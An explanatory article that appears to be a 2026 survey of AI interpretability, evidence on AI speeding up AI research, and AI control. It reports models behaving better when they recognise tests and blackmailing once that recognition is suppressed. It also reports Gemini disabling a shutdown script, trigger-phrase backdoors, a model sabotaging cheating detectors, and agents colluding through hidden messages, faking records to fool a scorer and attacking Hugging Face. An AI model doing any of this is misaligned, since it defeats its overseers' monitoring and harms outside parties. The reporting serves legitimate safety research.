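| Name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish → French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish → French | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

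On 50 questions with one unspoken step, swapping that step for another produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in a smaller model. Swapping the unspoken step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, as it should if the model works out the animal first. This is evidence against the worry that the swap worked simply because the "spider" direction contains some of the answer, "8".

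The last row of the table shows that Claude can write Spanish without using the direction for the word "Spanish", but needs it to answer questions about the language. When the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each token across many layers, accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero, while multiple-choice scores barely changed. They compare the word directions to the "global workspace" of a neuroscientific theory, in which the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the result does not settle the question.

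The lens has large gaps. It covers only concepts that are a single token long, and it finds mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Word directions also account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. Anthropic did the main experiments on its own models, whose parameters it does not publish, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments. It did invite comments from outside experts. Two of them, Dehaene and Naccache, describe in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) how the findings changed partly in response to their questions.

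### Four assumptions

Simon and colleagues list four assumptions behind most work of this kind:

- Features correspond to directions in the space of activations (linear representability).
- Features and circuits sit in particular parts of the network (locality).
- Each one matters for only a small fraction of inputs (sparsity).
- Networks assemble complicated computations from simpler modules (compositionality).

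The swaps are good evidence for directions, at least for concepts such as animals and countries, but they work poorly on number words. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or its directions for numbers may not match the words. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle requires two directions, so a researcher looking for a single "Tuesday" direction would miss how the model counts from Tuesday to Friday.

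Evidence is mixed on whether a model's abilities depend on a few identifiable components. Attention heads are the components that carry information between tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues picked out the 1% in the relevant layers that best relay word directions. In one experiment, they planted a concept in Claude's activations and asked Claude whether it detected anything. Disabling those heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while disabling the same number of random heads did not lower it. But *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2023 study of DeepMind's Chinchilla in which researchers spent months finding the components behind one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so other parts of the model must have been involved.

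Typically only about 25 word directions are active at once, out of a whole vocabulary, which is consistent with sparsity. The evidence for compositionality is mixed. A single swap of France for China changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, but across 16 types of question, such swaps gave the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Both assumptions seem to be useful approximations, but nobody can yet say in advance where they will fail.

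### How much explanation to expect

Some researchers still hope to explain a whole model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in April 2025 for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He also expected interpretability to help where the law requires an explanation for a decision, and to help scientists learn from models that predict DNA and protein data. The main safety benefit is that a complete explanation could show that a model has no hidden aim, while researchers with a partial explanation can say only that they searched for one and did not find it.

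Nanda, who reverse-engineered the addition network and now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has largely given up on explaining models in full. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says his team was disappointed by progress on full explanation, including the team's own. The team now picks a specific safety problem, finds a measurable task to stand in for it and tries the simplest methods first.

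The team's experience with sparse autoencoders explains much of the change. The team spent much of 2024 making the autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately and sparsely, but did not learn whether better scores made them more useful. It had predicted that detectors built on the autoencoders' features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. Sparse autoencoders are still good at finding things nobody was looking for. Researchers who already know what they want to detect can often use a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that probes are "really boring" but work.

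His main example of success is Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's tests had dropped to zero because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not improve on this simple method.

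One critic of Nanda's statement replied that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their discoveries would be good for. Nanda's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. The team also cannot rule out that efforts to explain models fully would succeed with more time.

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone will ever be able to read a large model's workings. They compare such a model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking molecules. The parameters of a frontier model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If so little text captured what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. A short explanation has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The field's record also troubles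 Hendrycks and Hiscott. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of a network's layers with random values.

The argument about size is strong against a complete explanation that one person could follow. It is much weaker against a narrow question, such as whether a model recognised a test, because the answer need not describe everything else in the model. They judged the field's returns "roughly nonexistent" in May 2025, before the Sonnet 4.5 audit. They recommend studying and altering patterns of activity across many neurons, which they call representation engineering. Anthropic did something close to this in the audit, so in practice their position is nearer to Nanda's than their title suggests.

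### What the model writes down

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is easier to use as evidence because a person or another AI system can read it without access to the model's activations.

Nanda's team used this to investigate why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a series of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority. To test that explanation rather than take the model's account on trust, the researchers changed the instructions to make clear that the shutdown took priority, and the model then complied every time.

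Some evidence suggests that the written steps help the model reach its answer. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the word directions, Claude's answers to school mathematics problems suffered much less if it could write out its working. But models also do short calculations without writing them out. When asked for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 gave only the answer, while the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. A chain of thought can therefore leave out some of a model's reasoning even if it reports the rest accurately.

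In mid-2025, a paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that written reasoning was a less dependable guide in GPT-6 Astra than in the previous model. The company said that it still wants to preserve such monitoring, but that developers also need other ways to audit models.

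Model design may weaken this evidence further. A looped transformer passes information through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reported that Astra's use of the technique had alarmed safety experts. They worried less about Astra itself than about rivals extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

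### Showing what a model is disposed to do

Before releasing a model, a developer has to rely mostly on how it behaves in tests. In one test, Claude has access to a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. Ordinarily, that would suggest that it would attempt blackmail less than about 1.7% of the time in situations like these.

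But in 71% of the runs the model wrote that it was probably in a test. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", which cut that figure to 3%. The model then attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs (7%), though it still usually refused on ethical grounds. Removing those directions may have disturbed its judgement in other ways, so the rate in real use may differ. Still, the first result made the model look safer than it was.

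Researchers can test how much such a tool misses by deliberately giving a model a problem to detect. One team trained a model to do what the flawed scoring systems used in its training rewarded, and to hide this. "Reward" or "bias" appeared near the top of the lens's word list even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", and neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim.

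A clean result is more reassuring when the tool has a lower miss rate. Suppose that 5% of new models have a dangerous hidden aim, and that a tool detects 90% of these and gives a false alarm on 5% of the rest. A clean result then lowers the chance of a hidden aim from 5% to about 0.6%. If the tool catches only half of the aims that nobody planted, the chance is still 2.7%. Nobody knows the miss rate for unplanted aims, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the word directions.

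Today's tools can therefore give a developer good reason to delay a release, but much weaker reason to go ahead with one. That would change if independent auditors could reliably find aims they had not planted, and if their predictions proved correct once the public was using the model. A developer could then use a clean audit as serious evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer would have to repeat the audit after any further training, because training can change what the tools find. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the lens found "pain" and "now" in a Claude model before post-training, and "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the same place afterwards.

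## Whether automated research speeds itself up

A developer has to do a new audit for each model, and the time available depends on how soon the next model arrives. If AI speeds up AI research, that time could keep shrinking, shrink once and then hold steady, or shrink and then lengthen again as improvements get harder to find.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, written years before ChatGPT, identified the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. Researchers have since tried to estimate those returns, and in 2026 they got much more data from inside AI companies.

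### A formula for the feedback

Economists who study research often use a model with two opposing forces. Let A be the capability of AI, R the research effort and g the growth rate of A:

g = A^(−β) × R^λ

The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder the next improvement becomes as A rises. If β is 0.8 and effort stays the same, doubling A cuts the growth rate to 57% of what it was. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate. λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work.

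With human researchers, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation R could grow with A, since each gain in efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. If R rises in exact proportion to A, the formula reduces, in suitable units, to

g = A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if it is smaller. (The economists' r is λ divided by β.) Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, that is about 87% as long. With λ = 1 and β = 1.25, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones go like this:

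| | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 14.3 months |
| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 12 months | 17.0 months |
| Sixth doubling | 6.0 months | 12 months | 28.5 months |
| Time for all of the first ten | 5.8 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |

At the second doubling, the outer columns differ by a factor of less than 1.4, which current measurements could easily miss. By the tenth doubling, they are almost 19 years apart.

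The middle column is ordinary exponential growth. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, points out that a savings account paying 1% interest also grows exponentially and never makes its owner suddenly rich. The same post argues that the growth rate of machine intelligence cannot become infinite. In the β = 0.8 column, it would become infinite after about 7.7 years, so the formula has to stop applying before then. But growth can outpace an exponential for several years without becoming infinite, and that would be enough to worry about.

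The timing also depends on the starting speed. With λ = 1 and the values of r that Chan and colleagues used, the formula gives their tenfold rise within a year and a half only if the first doubling takes roughly two to six months. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenfold rise would take at least three years with the same values.

### When computing power is scarce

Researchers also need chips on which to test their ideas. Suppose that labour, L, and computing power, C, combine like this, where s is the weight of labour:

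R = L^s × C^(1 − s)

If L rises in proportion to A but C stays fixed, R rises only as A^s, so progress accelerates only if λs, not just λ, exceeds β. With λ = 1, β = 0.8 and s = 0.5, each doubling of A takes 23% longer than the last. The same λ and β would produce an explosion if R depended only on labour.

This version assumes that labour can partly replace chips, as when a researcher thinks for longer and runs fewer experiments. If nothing can replace chips, extra researchers add nothing once every chip is in use, and each doubling takes 74% longer than the last. Better methods might let researchers learn the same thing from smaller experiments, which would have much the same effect as buying more chips.

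Companies do keep buying chips, which leads to a fourth possibility. If C grows at a steady rate and the feedback is too weak for an explosion, progress eventually settles at β / (β − λs) times the pace that a fixed human workforce would reach with the same chips. With the numbers above, that is 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7 times. A permanent doubling requires a λs of only 0.4, half of what an explosion requires. AI could therefore permanently double the speed of AI research without causing an explosion, so a doubling would not by itself show that an explosion is coming.

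### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the actual speed comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and the efficiency of its methods, headcounts, staff surveys and its spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

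METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. From October 2025, AECI scores for Anthropic's models rose an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence they had seen, most of the METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

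METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It thought AI probably explained most of it, and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) puts METR's estimate at about 80%. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the increase is 0.72, and adding that to 1 gives the multiple of about 1.7 behind the November forecasts. That multiple is much less certain than the 1.9, because nobody can observe how the year would have gone without AI. METR called its 80% tentative and thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

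METR also looked for bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, new methods, or computing power for training or experiments. It found no significant ones, but its view changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it was not confident in its final view. The formula with scarce computing power shows how much depends on whether a bottleneck exists. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders cannot examine METR's reasoning.

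METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material. It warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

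### How firm is the doubling?

The 1.9 is a ratio, so it depends on the earlier pace as much as on the recent one. Lorica reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. The figure may be lower because Anthropic's early models improved unusually slowly, a possibility METR lists among the ways it might have overestimated the acceleration. AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year. That is 1.9 times an earlier pace of 15 points, but would be only 1.45 times a pace of 20. A company that had been behind and was catching up would show an acceleration even if AI were not speeding up its research.

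The shape of the trend is also uncertain. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds another 10 points at once. The index rises 25 points that year, about 1.7 times the usual amount, but only 15 the next. Anthropic's public models fit this pattern fairly well, with the jump at Mythos. The unreleased models make this explanation harder to defend because they stay on the steeper trend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw three of them, which finished training between July and October.

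A mixture of the two remains possible. In a LessWrong post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) refitted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. This was one forum user's quick exercise on a small number of points, but it shows that the published data are not enough to distinguish a steady doubling from a smaller acceleration that includes a lucky year.

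| Analysis | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR's estimate with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| dprkay's refit | 1.63, plus a jump at Mythos |

AECI also favours tasks that a computer or a language model can mark. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, describe METR's worry that "messy" work, in which nobody can say precisely what counts as success, may not have sped up in the same way. If Narayanan is right that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the result, AECI measures AI on the tasks where its progress should look best.

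METR also gives reasons why 1.9 may be too low. Some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended, and AECI has at times grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. On balance, some acceleration at Anthropic looks likely, and a doubling is a reasonable central estimate, but the ratio is too uncertain to be a good basis for judging whether the pace is still rising.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

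In interviews and informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said that AI made them about 12 times as productive, on average. A few months earlier, employees using Mythos 5 had reported a figure half as large. It seems odd that a company whose staff work 12 times as fast should make progress only twice as fast.

But the two figures are compatible if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 52 days' worth of it go 12 times as fast. Those 52 days shrink to 4.3 and the other 48 stay the same, so the project takes 52.3 days, which is 1.9 times as fast overall.

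| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed if that share goes 12 times as fast | Overall speed if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1.9 times | 2.1 times |
| 80% | 3.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 7.7 times | 20 times |
| 100% | 12 times | No limit |

Even infinitely fast AI would only slightly improve on the present doubling if it were confined to the same 52%. By the same arithmetic, doubling AI's speed on that share from 6 times to 12 times raises the overall speed from about 1.8 to 1.9 times the original speed. Any large further gain has to come from AI taking on work that people still do at the old speed, including waiting for a training run to finish.

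The staff figures may also be too high. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a survey of how employees used the company's models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing could influence the answers. Its own earlier research had shown that people judge such things badly. An employee may also count work she would never have bothered to do without AI. That work is a gain, but it is rarely worth as much as the hours it would have taken her.

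Counts of code have a similar weakness. In June Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code to its software each day as in 2024, and called the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity.

The company's other headline figure comes closer to measuring automation. In August, AI completed 26% of the company's R&D with only high-level human supervision. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of the year. Extrapolating a share is risky because companies tend to automate the easiest work first. "Nearly all" also covers very different outcomes, since in the table, moving from 95% to 100% changes the overall speed more than moving from 52% to 80%.

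### Minutes instead of hours

Ramez Naam argues that the acceleration disappears when models are measured on real work. In September, OpenAI published figures on how often its models complete tasks that come up in its own research. It updated them in November, and Google published a similar set. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the models can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is more favorable to the models than the company's own, because he allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the software tools. Forecasts based on benchmark scores imply tasks 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

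Part of the gap is because METR bases its task lengths on how long generally skilled programmers take, while an expert in the relevant field might finish in as little as a tenth of the time. That still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

A constant gap would not much trouble people who expect an explosion. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, real work would lag the benchmarks by about 20 months. Naam's stronger point is that the gap widened from June to October.

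Four months is a short period, though, and researchers may hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which would hold the success rate down. Anthropic's staff also told METR that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone. A researcher who gets reliable help with a hundred 15-minute jobs can work much faster without giving an AI system a week-long project. OpenAI's figures are therefore better evidence that full automation isn't close than that the pace of progress hasn't doubled. Anthropic has not released comparable data, which Naam calls irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

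### Paying for speed

According to Naam's summary, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of Anthropic's acceleration, and they leave open how much of the gain came from AI. In the formula, doubling R doubles g when λ is 1, whether the extra effort comes from AI or from hiring. If a company speeds up its research by spending more, the speed-up lasts only while its spending keeps rising. Rising costs are also what one would expect if ideas were getting harder to find.

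METR's finding rules out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but it doesn't rule out a company spending more on staff, experiments and running AI agents.

The dispute over whether automated research speeds itself up is partly about accounting. If Anthropic spends another $100 million on running Claude for its researchers, an economist can count that money as a larger research input, while METR can count it as a larger contribution from AI. If a dollar spent on agents buys much more research than it did a year earlier, the speedup comes from better AI, but if it buys about the same amount, the speedup comes mostly from higher spending.

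### Is the feedback strong enough?

In July 2026 Parker Whitfill and the economist Tom Cunningham discussed a new model of how AI may accelerate AI research, and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration. Under the formula, growth accelerates only if a 1% rise in A raises research effort by more than β/λ per cent, or 0.8% in the example with β = 0.8.

The project that AI speeds up 1.9-fold falls far short of this condition. If AI gets 1% faster at the same 52% of the work, research as a whole gets only about 0.08% faster, because the other 48% takes up most of the time. If AI sped up 95% of the work, the overall gain would still be only 0.6%. AI would have to speed up about 98% of the work for a gain in its speed alone to meet the condition.

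The best reply is that a better model takes on new work as well as doing its present work faster. Suppose that one doubling of A made AI 24 times as fast as a person instead of 12, and also raised its share of the work from 52% to 73%. Research effort would then rise by 74%, which is about what the condition requires. So the feedback could be too weak today and become strong enough within a model generation or two, if AI's share of the work grows that quickly. Chan and colleagues hold a similar view. The disagreement is mainly about whether the work AI does not yet do is work that better models will take on next, or is hard for some lasting reason.

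### Anthropic's own threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out further conditions on Anthropic's safety threshold of two years of progress in one. The company can meet the threshold by either observing the doubling or expecting it. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and it must seem likely that continuing the trend would bring still greater acceleration. The policy distinguishes this threshold from doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier to achieve.

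Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, but said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR read both versions and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Even so, most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not passed a factor of two by mid-July.

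On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and did not claim to have observed the required effect in current models. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain.

There is good reason for counting expectations, because a benchmark trend shows faster research only after the research has produced a model. Anthropic admitted in the same series of filings that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But the announcement helps little in judging whether the acceleration will continue. The company did not specify which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and its forecasts are among the material it made METR leave out.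 On 5 November, McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that in METR's tests of public models, the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly, and that this improvement was getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, OpenAI released a record of how its models' perplexity has improved over time in pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. It asked other companies to do the same and proposed using the measure to pace the industry. Perplexity equals e^L, where L is the average error in a scaling law. An L of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Companies would find perplexity harder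 to distort than a benchmark score if they all measured it on the same text. But it has the same limits as L: it leaves out post-training and reveals little about any particular ability.

### What 2027 could show

If Anthropic's index rises by about 29 points again while AI's share of the company's research keeps growing and staff report ever larger gains, that would favour the view that the pace of progress rose once and stayed at the higher level. AI would be doing more of the work without increasing the pace further, as the formula predicts when computing power or some other scarce input limits progress. A smaller rise, closer to 15 points, would suggest that much of the doubling in pace came from catching up or from one unusually good model.

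A continuing acceleration would have to be large for anyone to be sure of it. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to 23 to 43 points a year, so a reading of 35 would not show whether progress was still accelerating. A reading well above 43, without a matching rise in spending, would be strong evidence of feedback, especially if OpenAI's perplexity record or another company's index showed the same thing. Rapid growth in the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models complete would also be strong evidence, since Naam's case depends on that growth being slow. METR could also find that AI was making important contributions to training without human help, which it had not found in November.

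Anthropic's decisions will make the readings harder to interpret. In late November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of six weeks or more. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities. If the company made no progress during those six weeks, a true pace of 1.9 would show up over the year as about 1.7. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify either date. If progress slows in 2027, outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether researchers ran short of ideas or the company held back.

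A company could answer part of the question by giving some of its research teams, chosen at random, last year's model for a month and measuring how much less they achieved than the other teams. The comparison would be imperfect because teams share code and ideas, but it would be better evidence than a Slack poll about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

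## Whether AI systems will stay under human control

The more research a company hands to AI agents, the more it depends on them to do what it intends. People who disagree about how safe this is tend to start from one of two views of AI, and Severin Field's survey found that experts cluster around these views. In the first, AI is a tool that does what its developers set it to do, so when it causes harm, somebody has misused it or has built or instructed it badly. In the second, a capable system is an agent that may acquire aims of its own and keep pursuing them when people want it to stop.

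Suppose a company tells an AI system to cut its storage bill, and the system deletes the backups. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool would correct the instruction and remove the system's permission to delete. Someone who thinks of it as an agent would also ask whether training had made the system generally prone to ignore what people obviously want. If so, the same problem would recur in tasks where nobody had thought to restrict it.

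### Why different aims might lead to the same behaviour

The best-known argument for the agent picture is instrumental convergence, which Steve Omohundro set out in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in 2012. According to this argument, systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, above all staying in operation and gaining resources. They would not need malice or a survival instinct to do so. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot that has to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch the coffee if they do.

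The argument's first premise is that capable systems will pursue goals, meaning they will choose actions for their expected results and find another route when one is blocked. Companies want such systems because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use. The main objection is that a trained network may have no stable goal, only many habits that different situations trigger. If so, predictions of its behaviour based on a single goal will often be wrong.

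The next premise is that staying in operation and gaining resources help with most goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this in 2021. As a simplified example, suppose that being switched off leads to one outcome, that staying on keeps nine others within reach, and that a system ranks the ten at random. Staying on is then favoured in 90% of the possible rankings. If staying on kept 99 outcomes within reach, the figure would be 99%. But training does not pick goals at random, so we can infer little from a count of possible goals about the ones that developers will actually produce. Many useful goals are also limited. For example, more resources would hardly help a system that has to book one train ticket by Friday.

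The argument also holds only if nothing in the system's goals outweighs these reasons. A robot that aims to fetch coffee *unless someone tells it to stop* has no reason to resist being switched off, and developers already train models to accept correction. It is harder to know whether models would still accept correction in situations their training did not cover.

Finally, the system has to be able to get what it seeks before anyone stops it. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly target this premise, proposing limited permissions, monitoring and automatic shutdown. Their critics answer that a sufficiently capable system might find flaws in these controls that the human designers missed.

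### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. They further trained GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions the researchers had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

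The same flawed code had almost no such effect when the user in the examples asked for it for use in a security class. So the change depended on what the code implied about the assistant as well as on the code itself. In another version, the model wrote flawed code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. It then gave misaligned answers almost only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have passed the model.

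Researchers at OpenAI later examined such models with a sparse autoencoder. They found features linked to morally bad characters in the models' original training text, and could make a model behave better or worse by changing the strength of one of these features. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely undid the damage. On this account, the easiest way for a network to fit examples of harmful code is to write as a character who would produce it, and such a character would also behave badly in other ways.

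This is another example of the generalisation problem. "Write insecure code" and "be harmful" both fit the 6,000 examples, just as two rules can turn 2 into 6. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found that a network can learn the narrow rule, but the general rule fits the data with smaller changes to the parameters, so ordinary training tends to produce it. Nobody had predicted the effect before Betley's team came across it.

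A late 2025 study at Anthropic came closer to showing harmful actions than tests based on answers to odd questions. Researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tests. In 12% of trials, the model then tried to sabotage code for detecting such cheating. When researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

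### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had also trained a model on tasks that rewarded cheating. In July 2026, the company launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. Most of the agents involved in what followed ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

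METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work alone but found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal service for installing software. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research colleague carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, gaining wide access to the company's systems and taking some private data.

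Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they set out to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have submitted the flags on the first day, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

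METR had AI agents sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Most gave several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
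| To reset the software they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, made these classifications, and METR did not have time to check them closely. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misrepresented some of what it read.

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. METR's evidence contradicts the claim that it didn't know. Agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, and one reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. At least 96 of the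 roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked records of what a command had done. These were small, obvious trials of a technique meant to deceive the scorer, and METR rarely saw agents reason about deceiving people.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May, and one internal team noticed late that month. The managers who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what the messages meant, and restarted the tests. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover the attack, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion.

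OpenAI has since paused some training and isolated its test systems more strictly. It now monitors the written reasoning of every model at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level whenever the model uses tools in training or evaluation. Staff have 30 minutes to show that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work. The company is also training its models to stop and report the problem when a task is broken.

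### Bad engineering or unintended ends

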